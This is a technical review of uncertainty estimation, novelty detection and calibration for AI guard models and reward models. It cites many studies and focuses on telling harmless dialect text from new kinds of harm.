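Comparing the groups with the highest and lowest error rates exaggerates the difference between groups, because chance alone makes some look better than others. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten groups with the same true error rate of 10%. With 100 texts per group, the average gap between the highest and lowest observed rates was 9.2 percentage points. With 400 texts per group, it was still 4.6 points.

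The bootstrap, a standard way to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, works badly here. When the true gap was 10 points, its 95% interval contained that gap in only 64–76% of simulations. Sabadin and colleagues instead recommend shuffling the results among the groups thousands of times to see how large a gap chance would produce. For PolyGuard's false-positive rates, shuffling produced an average gap of 12.6 points, slightly more than the observed 12.3.

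If the normal error rate is 10%, a test with about 200 texts per group has an 80% chance of detecting a group whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 texts per group. Each combination of novelty and harm that researchers compare is a separate group, so a study with four levels of novelty and two of harm would need about 1,600 texts to detect the larger difference and 6,400 to detect the smaller one.

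Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a difference between two groups, because it combines four averages instead of two. If the scores vary equally in all four groups, reaching the same precision takes twice as many texts per group. Matched pairs can reduce that number, because comparing two versions of the same text removes much of the variation between texts.

Near-copies add much less information than new texts. The implicit hate sentences in Multilingual HateCheck, for example, come from only about 20 templates per language. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that this repetition makes the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as with independent sentences. Researchers with a limited budget should therefore write new scenarios before adding more variations of existing ones.

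## Can uncertainty estimates tell a novel input from a dangerous one?

A classifier may give a text a risk score of 0.5 because the text is borderline or because it is unfamiliar. A joke about hitting a colleague is borderline if half of readers would find it threatening, and deciding how to treat it is a matter of policy. A harmless Yoruba proverb could get the same score from a classifier that had no Yoruba in its training data, and someone who reads Yoruba would need to review it. Several uncertainty estimates might distinguish these cases, and some detect unfamiliar text fairly well, but they don't establish whether that text is harmful.

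### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself. If half of well-informed readers find a joke threatening, a classifier should score it 0.5 even with unlimited training data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. If a classifier is uncertain about Yoruba text because it was trained on little of it, more Yoruba examples would reduce that uncertainty.

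One way to separate them is to train an ensemble, a group of classifiers that differ in their random starting weights or in the sample of data each one learns from. If every member gives a text 0.5, the uncertainty appears to be aleatoric. If the members give conflicting scores, the training data have not settled the answer, and the uncertainty is epistemic. To put numbers on this, researchers use entropy, which for a risk score p is

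H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at a score of 0.5 and falls to 0 as the score approaches 0 or 1. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

H(average score) = average of H(each member's score) + disagreement

The first part is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic uncertainty. In this example, the five members' scores average 0.5 for both texts.

| Text | Members' scores | Total | Aleatoric | Disagreement |
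|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Proverb | 0.05, 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.43 bits | 0.57 bits |

Disagreement reveals an unfamiliar input only if the ensemble's members go wrong in different ways. Kang and colleagues found that networks' outputs on unfamiliar inputs often drift towards the base rate, and all the members of an ensemble learn from much the same data. If half of the training texts were harmful, all five members could give the proverb about 0.5. The disagreement would be 0 bits, as it was for the joke, and the proverb would look borderline. If 8% were harmful, all five could give it 0.08, and it would look like ordinary harmless text.

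*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a further objection. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, but a Yoruba proverb is as foreign to a classifier trained on a billion English sentences as to one trained on a thousand. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Bayesian method that estimates a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. As they added training images, the range narrowed and the classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar images. The objection is probably weaker for ensembles of large networks, which can fit the same data in different ways and still disagree on other inputs.

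### What the other estimates measure

The simplest uncertainty estimate is top class probability, the probability a classifier assigns to its most likely answer. It is often lower for unfamiliar inputs because the classifier's outputs drift towards the base rate. But a harm classifier has only two possible answers, so its top class probability is the larger of the risk score and 1 minus the risk score. A risk score of 0.5 always gives a top class probability of 0.5, so this estimate cannot distinguish the joke from the proverb.

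An energy score uses information that the probability discards. Before a classifier outputs probabilities, it gives each class a raw score called a logit. The energy is

E = −ln(exp(logit for harmless) + exp(logit for harmful))

and higher values are supposed to indicate novelty. Logits of 8 and 8 give a risk score of 0.5, and so do logits of 0 and 0, but the energy is −8.7 in the first case and −0.7 in the second. The first pair would suit a joke with strong evidence on both sides, and the second a proverb that offers the classifier almost no evidence. However, ordinary training depends only on the difference between the logits, so nothing guarantees that their overall size will track familiarity.

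Distance methods look inside the network, usually at the vector of features just before the output. The Mahalanobis distance between a text's features f and the average features μ of a class is

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where Σ describes how widely the training texts spread in each direction. A gap of 3 units counts as 3 in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but as only 1 where it is 3. The novelty score is the distance to the nearest class. Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance to individual training texts instead, so they do not require each class to form a single cloud.

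Surprise responds to everything in the text, including spelling and style that have no bearing on harm.

### Tests on text

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compares surprise with top class probability on English datasets. The researchers trained a small language model and a classifier on each familiar dataset, then tested whether each model could pick out texts from a different dataset. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar text gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

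| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Surprise | Top class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Encyclopaedia entries of four types | Entries of ten other types | 0.754 | 0.888 |

Surprise separated film reviews from business reviews almost perfectly. The classifier, which judged whether reviews were positive, was justifiably confident on the business reviews, judging 94.4% of them correctly compared with 93.8% of the film reviews. For new topics that fitted none of the classifier's categories, its confidence was a better guide than surprise.

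These results suggest combining surprise with classifier confidence to tell a harmless dialect from a new kind of harm. A dialect changes the style of a text, so surprise should be high but the classifier should remain confident. Surprise and confidence should both be low for a new kind of harm, because it changes the meaning. But the classifier may confidently mislabel a new kind of harm, which, unlike a new topic, belongs to a category it already has. A dialect can also lower the classifier's confidence by changing the words it relies on.

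Repetition is easy to predict, so it can also make unusual text less surprising to a language model than normal text. One test set contained sentence pairs with "and true is true" added five times. The AUROC was 0.196, meaning the model usually gave these pairs lower surprise scores than normal text.

Li and colleagues tested top class probability and similar estimates on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar sentence pairs passed as familiar. So did more than 95% of the pairs from one unfamiliar dataset and more than 92% from another. Random scores would have let 95% through, so the estimates were almost useless here. In the earlier study, surprise did better on the first pair of datasets, with an AUROC of 0.757.

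Li and colleagues argue that such failures are built in, because a classifier learns only the features that help it separate its own classes. When they trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. A harm classifier could similarly represent a new scam much like an ordinary customer-service message if its training never required it to tell them apart. Larger models learn richer features, but the problem shrinks slowly. Even with features from a very large image model and a detector trained on examples of the unfamiliar images, the AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult test.

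Surprise avoids this problem but has another, which Li and colleagues illustrate with two bell curves. Familiar values centre on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally improbable under the familiar curve. But 2 is about seven times more probable under the unfamiliar curve than under the familiar one, and −2 is about 400 times less probable. Telling whether a value is from the unfamiliar curve therefore requires knowing what that curve looks like, which a model of the familiar data cannot show.

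### Novelty detectors in guard models

Detection figures for guard models can look much better than these. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a small guard model that flags a prompt as unfamiliar when its Mahalanobis distance is too large. It detected 95.5% of 1,050 unfamiliar prompts, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were unfamiliar. The method did better than energy scores, ensemble disagreement and a likelihood ratio, which compares a text's probability under the model and under a background model.

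However, all 1,050 unfamiliar prompts were harmful requests in disguise, while the 954 familiar prompts, a third of them safe, were in ordinary language. One of the ten disguises was translation into Zulu. A detector that flagged every Zulu sentence, including harmless ones such as recipes, would have scored perfectly on that part of the test. The result shows that the detector can find disguised attacks, but not how it would treat harmless prompts written in unusual ways.

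The detector had also been trained on 17,176 other disguised prompts as examples of unfamiliar text. Li and colleagues found that such examples help mainly when later inputs resemble them. They trained an image classifier with an extra "unfamiliar" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The classifier then labelled bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters, which looked more like porcupines, one of its familiar classes.

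In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), a team that included engineers at the security company Sangfor, tested AdaptiveGuard on new threats found in the traffic of Sangfor's own guard model. AdaptiveGuard's novelty detector flagged none of the examples of two new kinds of misinformation, which were written in ordinary prose. On four other threats, it flagged 20–60% of the examples as unfamiliar. About half of the examples in each set were harmless. The team was comparing AdaptiveGuard with its own system, but a detector trained to notice odd forms would be expected to miss threats written in ordinary prose.

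Novelty did not predict which kind of mistake Sangfor's guard model would make. Before retraining, it flagged 66.9% of harmless prompts that used an unfamiliar style of role-play. The larger problem with gambling requests, which its training had not covered, was missed harm. It caught only 42.6% of the harmful ones. Raising the risk score of everything unfamiliar would have caught more of the harmful gambling requests but also flagged more of the harmless role-play.

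### Confidence is a poor guide to borderline cases too

An uncertainty estimate can't separate borderline texts from unfamiliar ones unless it can be used to identify the borderline ones. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested this with a cheap commercial model that answers questions with probabilities, on 142,658 online comments for which the share of raters who had called each one toxic was known. If the model's confidence reflected aleatoric uncertainty, it should have been lowest for the comments that divided the raters most. When used to identify the most divisive quarter, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The model gave one sarcastic comment a toxicity score of 0.96, although only 30% of raters had called it toxic.

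Yadav raised the AUROC to 0.75 by also asking the model about six specific forms of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and averaging the entropy of the six answers. But on hate speech from a different platform, the AUROC fell to 0.52, even though the model could still classify those comments well. An estimate of aleatoric uncertainty can therefore stop working on unfamiliar data, which is where one would want to compare it with epistemic uncertainty.

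Some models are also very confident when they are wrong about harmless text. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, used general language models as moderators on seven safety benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 73 percentage points on harmless texts but only 3 on harmful ones. Its confidence would not have warned a user about many of these false positives. This problem can grow with novelty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that in tests on satellite images, setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on familiar images but did not help, or made things worse, as the images became less familiar.

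An alternative is to have a second model check the guard model's verdicts. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested this with 13 safety datasets, each time using a test dataset that had supplied none of the checker's examples. The best checker for each of the three guard models used GPT-5.4.

| Guard model | Accuracy of its verdicts | Accuracy of the best checker | Datasets where the checker did better |
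|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

The gains are large, but they may have little to do with estimating uncertainty. When a verdict can only be "safe" or "unsafe", predicting that it is wrong is the same as giving the opposite verdict. GPT-5.4 is much more capable than these small guard models, so it may just be a better judge of harm. Better judgment could still help a dialect speaker if it handles the dialect well, but the datasets focused on harmful requests and attacks, so they did not test this.

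### Uncertainty in reward models

Uncertainty is harder to measure in reward models because they learn only from differences between rewards. Two members of an ensemble can predict exactly the same preferences even if one gives every response 100 points more than the other. Measuring uncertainty by the spread of their rewards would then show a large disagreement where there is none. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models, recommends adding a penalty during training that keeps every member's rewards centred near zero.

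One of the methods it tests keeps a language model's features fixed and fits a simple Bayesian model on top of them. If z is the vector of features for a prompt and response, the uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

The matrix H adds up how the features of the two responses differed in each training pair, plus a small constant. The formula resembles Mahalanobis distance, and the uncertainty u is large when z points in a direction in which paired responses rarely differed. If both responses in every training pair were in English, a Hindi response could get a high uncertainty whether it was excellent or dangerous.

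The comparison also covers ensembles and dropout, which runs a model several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the reward changes. No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the features fixed did much better when the underlying model had already learned from preference data. Gains shrank as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They tested whether confident preferences were correct on a general benchmark, so the results do not show which method best detects unfamiliar responses.

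Other reward models predict a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. The width of the range captures aleatoric uncertainty, such as disagreement between raters about a blunt but accurate answer. A survey, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), describes Bayesian methods as generally more robust on OOD inputs because they capture epistemic uncertainty. That makes them a reasonable choice for finding gaps in the preference data, although Li and colleagues' results suggest that their advantage could fade as the data grow. High uncertainty about a reward means that the response's ranking is unreliable, not that the response is harmful.

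### A harmless dialect and a new kind of harm

The table shows how each estimate would probably treat a soup recipe in a dialect missing from the training data and a new kind of scam written in ordinary prose. These predictions are based on how the methods work and the failures above.

| Estimate | Harmless recipe in dialect | New scam in ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | Looks borderline if the risk score drifts to the middle | Looks safe if the classifier is confidently wrong |
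| Ensemble disagreement | High, unless the members share a default | Low if every member misses the scam |
| Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance | High if the features reflect dialect | High only if the features reflect what is new about the scam |
| Energy score | High if the dialect weakens both logits | Low if the scam resembles familiar safe text |
| Surprise | High | Low |

In many of these cases, the recipe would look more novel than the scam. If the scam were in an unfamiliar dialect too, both would look novel, and a detector would have no basis for ranking one above the other.

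Even a perfect novelty detector could not tell harmful prompts from harmless unfamiliar ones. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 unfamiliar prompts, of which 950 are harmless messages in various dialects and 50 are a new kind of harm. The detector flags all 1,000. A flagged prompt has a 5% chance of being harmful, the same as any unfamiliar prompt, so the flag doesn't help identify the harmful ones. Blocking every flagged prompt would stop the 50 harmful prompts but also the 950 harmless ones. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* also warns that someone could deliberately use a detector to identify and discriminate against groups whose writing differs from the training data.

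Separating dangerous inputs from merely unfamiliar ones requires evidence about harm itself, such as what the prompt asks for and what the answer would enable someone to do. Sangfor's system selects unfamiliar conversations for people to judge. It calculates each conversation's average distance from its ten nearest training examples and keeps those that score higher than 99% of the training examples. Once at least 30 similar conversations accumulate, security staff read them and decide whether they are a new category of harm, a harmless change in what people write, or noise.

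## What can calibration correct, and what can it not?

If a guard model scores unfamiliar text too high, the easiest remedy is to keep the model and adjust its scores. Most calibration methods adjust every score by the same rule, which can make the scores more accurate as probabilities but leaves the order of the texts unchanged. A harmless recipe in Scots that scored above a threat in standard English will still score above it. Changing that order takes extra information, such as labelled examples in Scots.

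### Measuring calibration error

When a well-calibrated classifier is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. To measure how far a classifier falls short of this, researchers sort its verdicts into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps. If n_b of the N verdicts fall in bin b, the expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in b − average confidence in b|

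The table works this out for 1,000 verdicts by a hypothetical guard model.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |

The calibration error is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.5 points. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so this model is overconfident.

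A low overall calibration error can hide large errors for small groups. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 texts a risk score of 0.30. Of the 900 in standard English, 288 are harmful (32%), and of the 100 in a dialect, 12 are harmful (12%). In total, 300 of the 1,000 texts are harmful, so the score looks perfectly calibrated, yet it overstates the risk of the dialect texts by 18 percentage points.

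### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a number T, which developers fit to labelled examples. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875 and a score of 0.02 becomes 0.125.

If the Scots recipe scores 0.70 and the threat 0.60, the same adjustment gives 0.60 and 0.55. The recipe still ranks higher, as it would for any positive T. With a threshold of 0.50, no verdict changes. With any other threshold, verdicts may change, but developers could get the same verdicts by moving the threshold instead of adjusting the scores.

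Hu applied temperature scaling to six general language models, choosing the temperature T on half of the texts and testing it on the other half. All six models were overconfident, with best temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged 85% of harmless texts, had the highest temperature. At T = 9, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62, which reflects the reliability of the model's flags much better, but the model still flags just as many harmless texts.

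### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed study of calibration in guard models, tested nine models on twelve public datasets. Average calibration error ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% for prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% for responses. Liu, Huang and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. Six models tended to be overconfident. The exceptions were two versions of Nvidia's Aegis guard and MD-Judge, which screens only responses.

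Some of this error may come from disagreement about what counts as harmful, since a guard model that confidently applies one policy will look overconfident when the labels follow another. WildGuard's calibration error was 5.0% on XSTest but 33.8% on a dataset from OpenAI.

The developers of the original Llama Guard trained it on responses from Llama models. When Liu and colleagues tested it on responses to attacks, its calibration error was 10.5% for responses written by Llama 2, but between 23% and 49% for those written by nine other chatbots. Unfamiliar writing may have made its confidence less reliable, but each chatbot supplied only 33 to 69 responses, and Llama Guard 3 did not show the same pattern.

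They then tried to correct the scores by choosing each model's temperature on XSTest, which has 450 prompts, and applying it to the other datasets. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. This method measures the guard model's bias towards "safe" or "unsafe" on an input with no content, such as a single space, and removes that bias from every score. The table averages their results across guard models.

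| Average calibration error | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, six models | 21.1% | 20.5% | 21.5% |
| Prompts, without WildGuard | 22.4% | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| Responses, nine models | 21.3% | 19.8% | 26.4% |

Contextual calibration helped five of the six models on prompts, by up to 2.9 points. It helped more on prompts that used attacks, where the average error fell from about 51% to 44%. But it made most models worse on responses.

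Liu and colleagues gained much less from temperature scaling than Hu did. The two studies used different models and also chose the temperature differently. Hu chose it on texts from the same datasets used for testing, whereas Liu and colleagues mostly had to choose it on one dataset and apply it to others. When they chose it on 100 examples from the training data of one test dataset, it worked better on that dataset. A correction can therefore fail on unfamiliar data, just as a classifier can. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) addresses this by training one calibrator on three language models and testing it on four others and on new tasks, including toxicity detection.

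Contextual calibration raised WildGuard's average error on prompts from 14.4% to 24.1%. Given a single space, WildGuard put the probability of "safe" at 99.5%, which was reasonable because a blank message is harmless. Calibration offsets that score by adding 5.3 to the log-odds of harm for every text, so a prompt with a risk score of 0.02 would move to about 0.80.

This method also keeps the ranking, because it shifts every text's log-odds by the same amount. If the scores of unfamiliar texts drift towards a default, a single shift cannot correct them, because each text needs a correction that depends on how far its score has drifted.

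Liu and colleagues also tested batch calibration, which estimates a model's bias toward one label from its average prediction over many unlabelled texts. On 100 prompts that were all harmful, it raised Llama Guard 3's calibration error from 7.6% to 24.9%, because it treated real harm as bias. Developers would risk the same mistake if they lowered the scores of texts in a dialect until their average matched that of standard English texts, without checking what share of each group was harmful.

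### Correcting for the base rate

Guard models often learn from data in which about half the examples are harmful, but most users of a chatbot ask for nothing dangerous. If harmful texts make up a share π_train of the training data and π_use of real traffic, the corrected score comes from

new odds = old odds × [π_use / (1 − π_use)] ÷ [π_train / (1 − π_train)]

When a model is trained on data that is 50% harmful and used on data that is 1% harmful, this correction divides the odds by 99. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 1/99, or a probability of 0.01.

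| Text | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and probably harmful | 0.9 | 0.083 |
| Unfamiliar, with no useful signal | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Familiar and harmless | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

A score of 0.01 is correct for the unfamiliar text if 1% of unfamiliar texts are also harmful. With a threshold of 0.05, the text would now pass, and a speaker of an unfamiliar dialect would not be falsely flagged. But a harmful text with an equally weak signal would pass too.

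After the correction, the unfamiliar text still ranks above familiar harmless text, with a score about 50 times as high. If a company has staff to check the 1,000 highest-scoring messages each day, the correction doesn't change which messages they see. The correction also assumes that harmful and harmless texts each look the same in use as they did in training, which isn't true of unfamiliar text.

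The base rate also affects which moderator is best. Hu calculated the cost of errors as

cost = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the share of harmful texts and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false positive. OLMo-2 7B misses 54% of harmful texts but flags only 10% of harmless ones, while Qwen2.5 32B misses 9% and flags 19%. If the two errors are equally bad and half the texts are harmful, OLMo's cost is 0.32 and Qwen's is 0.14. If 1% are harmful, the costs are 0.10 and 0.19, so OLMo becomes the better choice. Developers who test only on balanced data could therefore choose a model that flags far too much in ordinary use.

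### Changing what the score means

Some newer systems replace the usual risk score instead of adjusting it. A score of 0.5 could mean an even chance of serious harm or the certainty of something mildly unpleasant. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to rate severity from 0 to 100, so that a strict service could block everything above 20 and a permissive one only what scores above 60.

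One test compared FlexGuard with existing guard models on 4,000 prompts and responses that people had sorted into five levels of severity. For each of three policies, from strict to loose, the existing models used the threshold that worked best on separate examples. F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100, combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts caught. On prompts, Qwen3Guard scored 83.0 under the strict policy but 67.1 under the loose one, so its ranking did not separate moderate from severe harm well, and moving the threshold couldn't fix that. FlexGuard scored between 78.3 and 84.0 under all three policies.

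FlexGuard's training scores came from another language model, whose severity ratings matched people's for 72% of prompts and 65% of responses. If that model overrates unfamiliar wording, FlexGuard will learn to do the same. All the data were in English.

A different approach could, in principle, cancel the effect of surprise. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trained a guard model that estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe. The score is the difference:

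s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

Suppose a Scots spelling makes a message 100 times less probable under both labels. Both logarithms fall by 4.6, so the score stays the same. If odd spellings were more common in the unsafe training examples, the logarithm for the unsafe label would fall less than the other and the score would rise. The method could therefore remove the effect of surprise alone but leave a spurious association between spelling and harm. This is only an inference from the formula, because Lek and colleagues did not test dialects. Part of their training rewards only the difference between the two terms, so surprise may not cancel in practice.

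Their model's average calibration error was 8.8%, compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard. It correctly passed 88% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, compared with 77% for WildGuard and 80% for the largest Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 3 passed 95% but was worse at classifying harm overall. Another system, *ProbGuard* (2026), estimates risk from a chatbot's token probabilities before the chatbot has finished responding, and had lower calibration error than rival methods on nearly all the datasets tested.

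### Calibrating each group separately

The simplest way to change how texts from different groups rank against each other is to fit a separate correction for each group. Suppose 2% of Scots texts with a risk score of 0.50 are harmful, compared with 10% of standard English texts with a score of 0.20. Group-wise calibration changes the first score to 0.02 and the second to 0.10, so these Scots texts now rank below the English ones.

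Within each group, however, calibration usually doesn't change how texts are ranked. If the guard model gives every Scots text 0.50 because it can't process Scots, group-wise calibration gives them all 0.02, including the harmful ones. The scores would then be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding threats in Scots. Better detection would require a model that can tell harmful Scots texts from harmless ones.

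Group-wise calibration also needs many labels. If the true share of harm in a score band is 10%, 100 labelled texts give an estimate that is typically within 6 points. Doing this for ten score bands in each of ten dialects would take 10,000 labelled texts. The labels must come from people who know the dialects, or the correction will build the raters' errors into the scores.

A text can belong to several groups at once, such as a six-word message in Scots about hunting. Multicalibration is meant to make scores accurate for each of many overlapping groups. An algorithm finds a group and score band where the average score differs from the observed share of harmful texts by more than a chosen tolerance, then shifts those scores by the difference. It repeats this until it finds no gap larger than the tolerance. Because a text's final score depends on all the groups it belongs to, multicalibration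 can also change how texts within a dialect rank against each other.

Both methods require developers to list the groups in advance and be able to recognise them. A dialect that nobody listed gets whatever correction suits the broader groups it belongs to. Developers could instead define a group by its novelty score, for instance all texts far from the training data. But a correction based only on novelty would treat harmless dialect and new scams alike.

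### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each text a set of possible labels instead of a single score. The set can be {harmless}, {harmful} or both. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) sets out the standard procedure, which developers could apply to a guard model.

1. Take n labelled texts that the model did not train on, and calculate how badly the model did on each, such as 1 minus the probability it gave the correct label.
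2. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the n results from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new text, include every label whose result would be no higher than q.

With 999 labelled texts and an error rate of 10%, q is the 900th result. If q is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A text with a risk score of 0.02 gets {harmless}, one with 0.9 gets {harmful}, and one with 0.5 gets both. Getting both labels is a reason to send the text to a person.

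If the new texts come from the same source as the labelled ones, the set will contain the correct label at least 90% of the time, however poor the model. But this rate is an average over all texts. If a tenth of the texts are unfamiliar, the sets can be right for 95% of familiar texts and only 45% of unfamiliar ones and still be right for 90% overall.

Ideally the guarantee would hold for each individual text, but Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, explain that this is impossible with finite data without assumptions about where the data come from. The usual compromise is a guarantee for each group. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes versions of this guarantee that allow groups to overlap and are closely related to multicalibration.

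These guarantees require labelled examples from every group. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested such a method on a classifier of toxic comments. The method beat the alternatives when groups averaged more than about 500 labelled comments. With 250 per group, it did worse than a simpler method that ignored the groups and only treated toxic and non-toxic comments separately. The guarantees were most accurate for groups with more than 2,000 comments.

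Some methods try to avoid naming groups. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a second model to estimate where the classifier is reliable, and forms groups from those estimates. This could protect speakers of a dialect that nobody thought to list, if the second model detects that the classifier does badly on it. Kaur and colleagues group inputs by the classifier's confidence and by a "trust score" that indicates when the confidence is misplaced, but they tested their method only on images.

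Even a guarantee that holds for unfamiliar text does not make the classifier better at judging it. If the classifier can't tell harmful Scots from harmless Scots, it meets a guarantee of including the correct label 90% of the time by giving most Scots texts both labels.

### Correcting reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) use "calibration" differently in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They call a reward model miscalibrated when it disagrees with most people about which response is better. They rewrote responses to exaggerate one of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs of responses per feature.

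To correct the reward models, the researchers changed the training data. When neither response in a pair had the feature, they had GPT-4o add it to the response that people had rejected, and they kept the "rejected" label. After further training on these counterfactual pairs, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their accuracy on RewardBench barely changed.

The results varied widely around the average. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models already favoured flattery less often than people did, and the new examples widened that gap. Before the correction, the models favoured jargon much more than people did, the opposite of what one would expect if unusual words always lowered rewards.

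The study did not test novelty, but developers could adapt the method to a dialect. They would rewrite both preferred and rejected responses in the dialect, keeping each response's original label, so that the reward model doesn't learn to reward the dialect. Unlike temperature scaling, this changes the ranking, but developers must know which feature to correct. *RewardExplainer* (2026) is designed to find such features automatically before rewriting the responses.

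Other methods give some training pairs more weight or remove an unwanted feature's influence. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the training pairs and raised a reward model's score by 14.2 percentage points on a test where the worse response has the more appealing style. But the model got worse on some safety questions, and they traced this decline to a small class of training pairs. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a method that subtracts the effect of length from finished reward models. In one model, it cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07.

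Developers could try to subtract the effect of surprise in the same way:

adjusted reward = r + α × surprise

Here α is the typicality bias, which was about 0.57 per unit of surprise in the HelpSteer ratings. Because nonsense is also surprising, a string of random words with a surprise of 10 would gain 4.6 points over a normal response with a surprise of 2. A chatbot trained on the adjusted reward might then learn to write gibberish. The subtraction would also remove any reasonable preference for clear writing.

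*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) suggests a safer design. It trains one model to predict the reward from length alone, then trains the reward model so that its scores are uncorrelated with that prediction but still match people's choices. Surprise could replace length in this design, and the requirement to match people's choices would help stop gibberish from scoring highest.

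*RLPR* (2025), a method for training chatbots to reason, already uses a related correction. Its reward is the probability the chatbot assigns to a known correct answer after reasoning, minus the probability it assigns without reasoning. Suppose reasoning raises the probability of an oddly worded answer from 0.2 to 0.5, and that of a plainly worded one from 0.6 to 0.7. The oddly worded answer gets the higher reward, 0.3 against 0.1, even though its final probability is lower. The subtraction therefore removes much of the penalty for unusual wording, but the reward measures how much the reasoning helped, not whether an answer is harmful.

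Another kind of reward calibration corrects for shifts between prompts. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces each response's reward with the share of a base model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. If every response to a Ukrainian prompt gets 8 extra points, as one response did in the comparison of 23 languages, the ranks stay the same and the shift disappears. But a dialect response that scores below standard-English responses to the same prompt will still rank below them. Ranks would also make a poor safety filter, because the least dangerous of several dangerous responses would rank high.

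### Sending uncertain cases to people

In selective prediction, a system decides only the cases it is likely to get right and leaves the rest to people. Hu measured the benefit with the six general language models. When a person reviewed the half of the texts with the lowest confidence, the average error rate on the other half was 15%, compared with 26% for all texts. The gain depended on how well low confidence predicted each model's errors. The error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 32.1% to 24.7% for OLMo-2. Temperature scaling can't improve these results, because it doesn't change how the texts rank by confidence.

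Reviewing half of all texts is too expensive for most services. Bachar, Levi and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Zefr, trained a small model to choose which verdicts people should review (*LLM Performance Predictors*, 2026). The small model uses the LLM moderator's token probabilities and stated confidence. It also uses two special answers the moderator can give, one for incomplete evidence and one for cases the policy doesn't cover.

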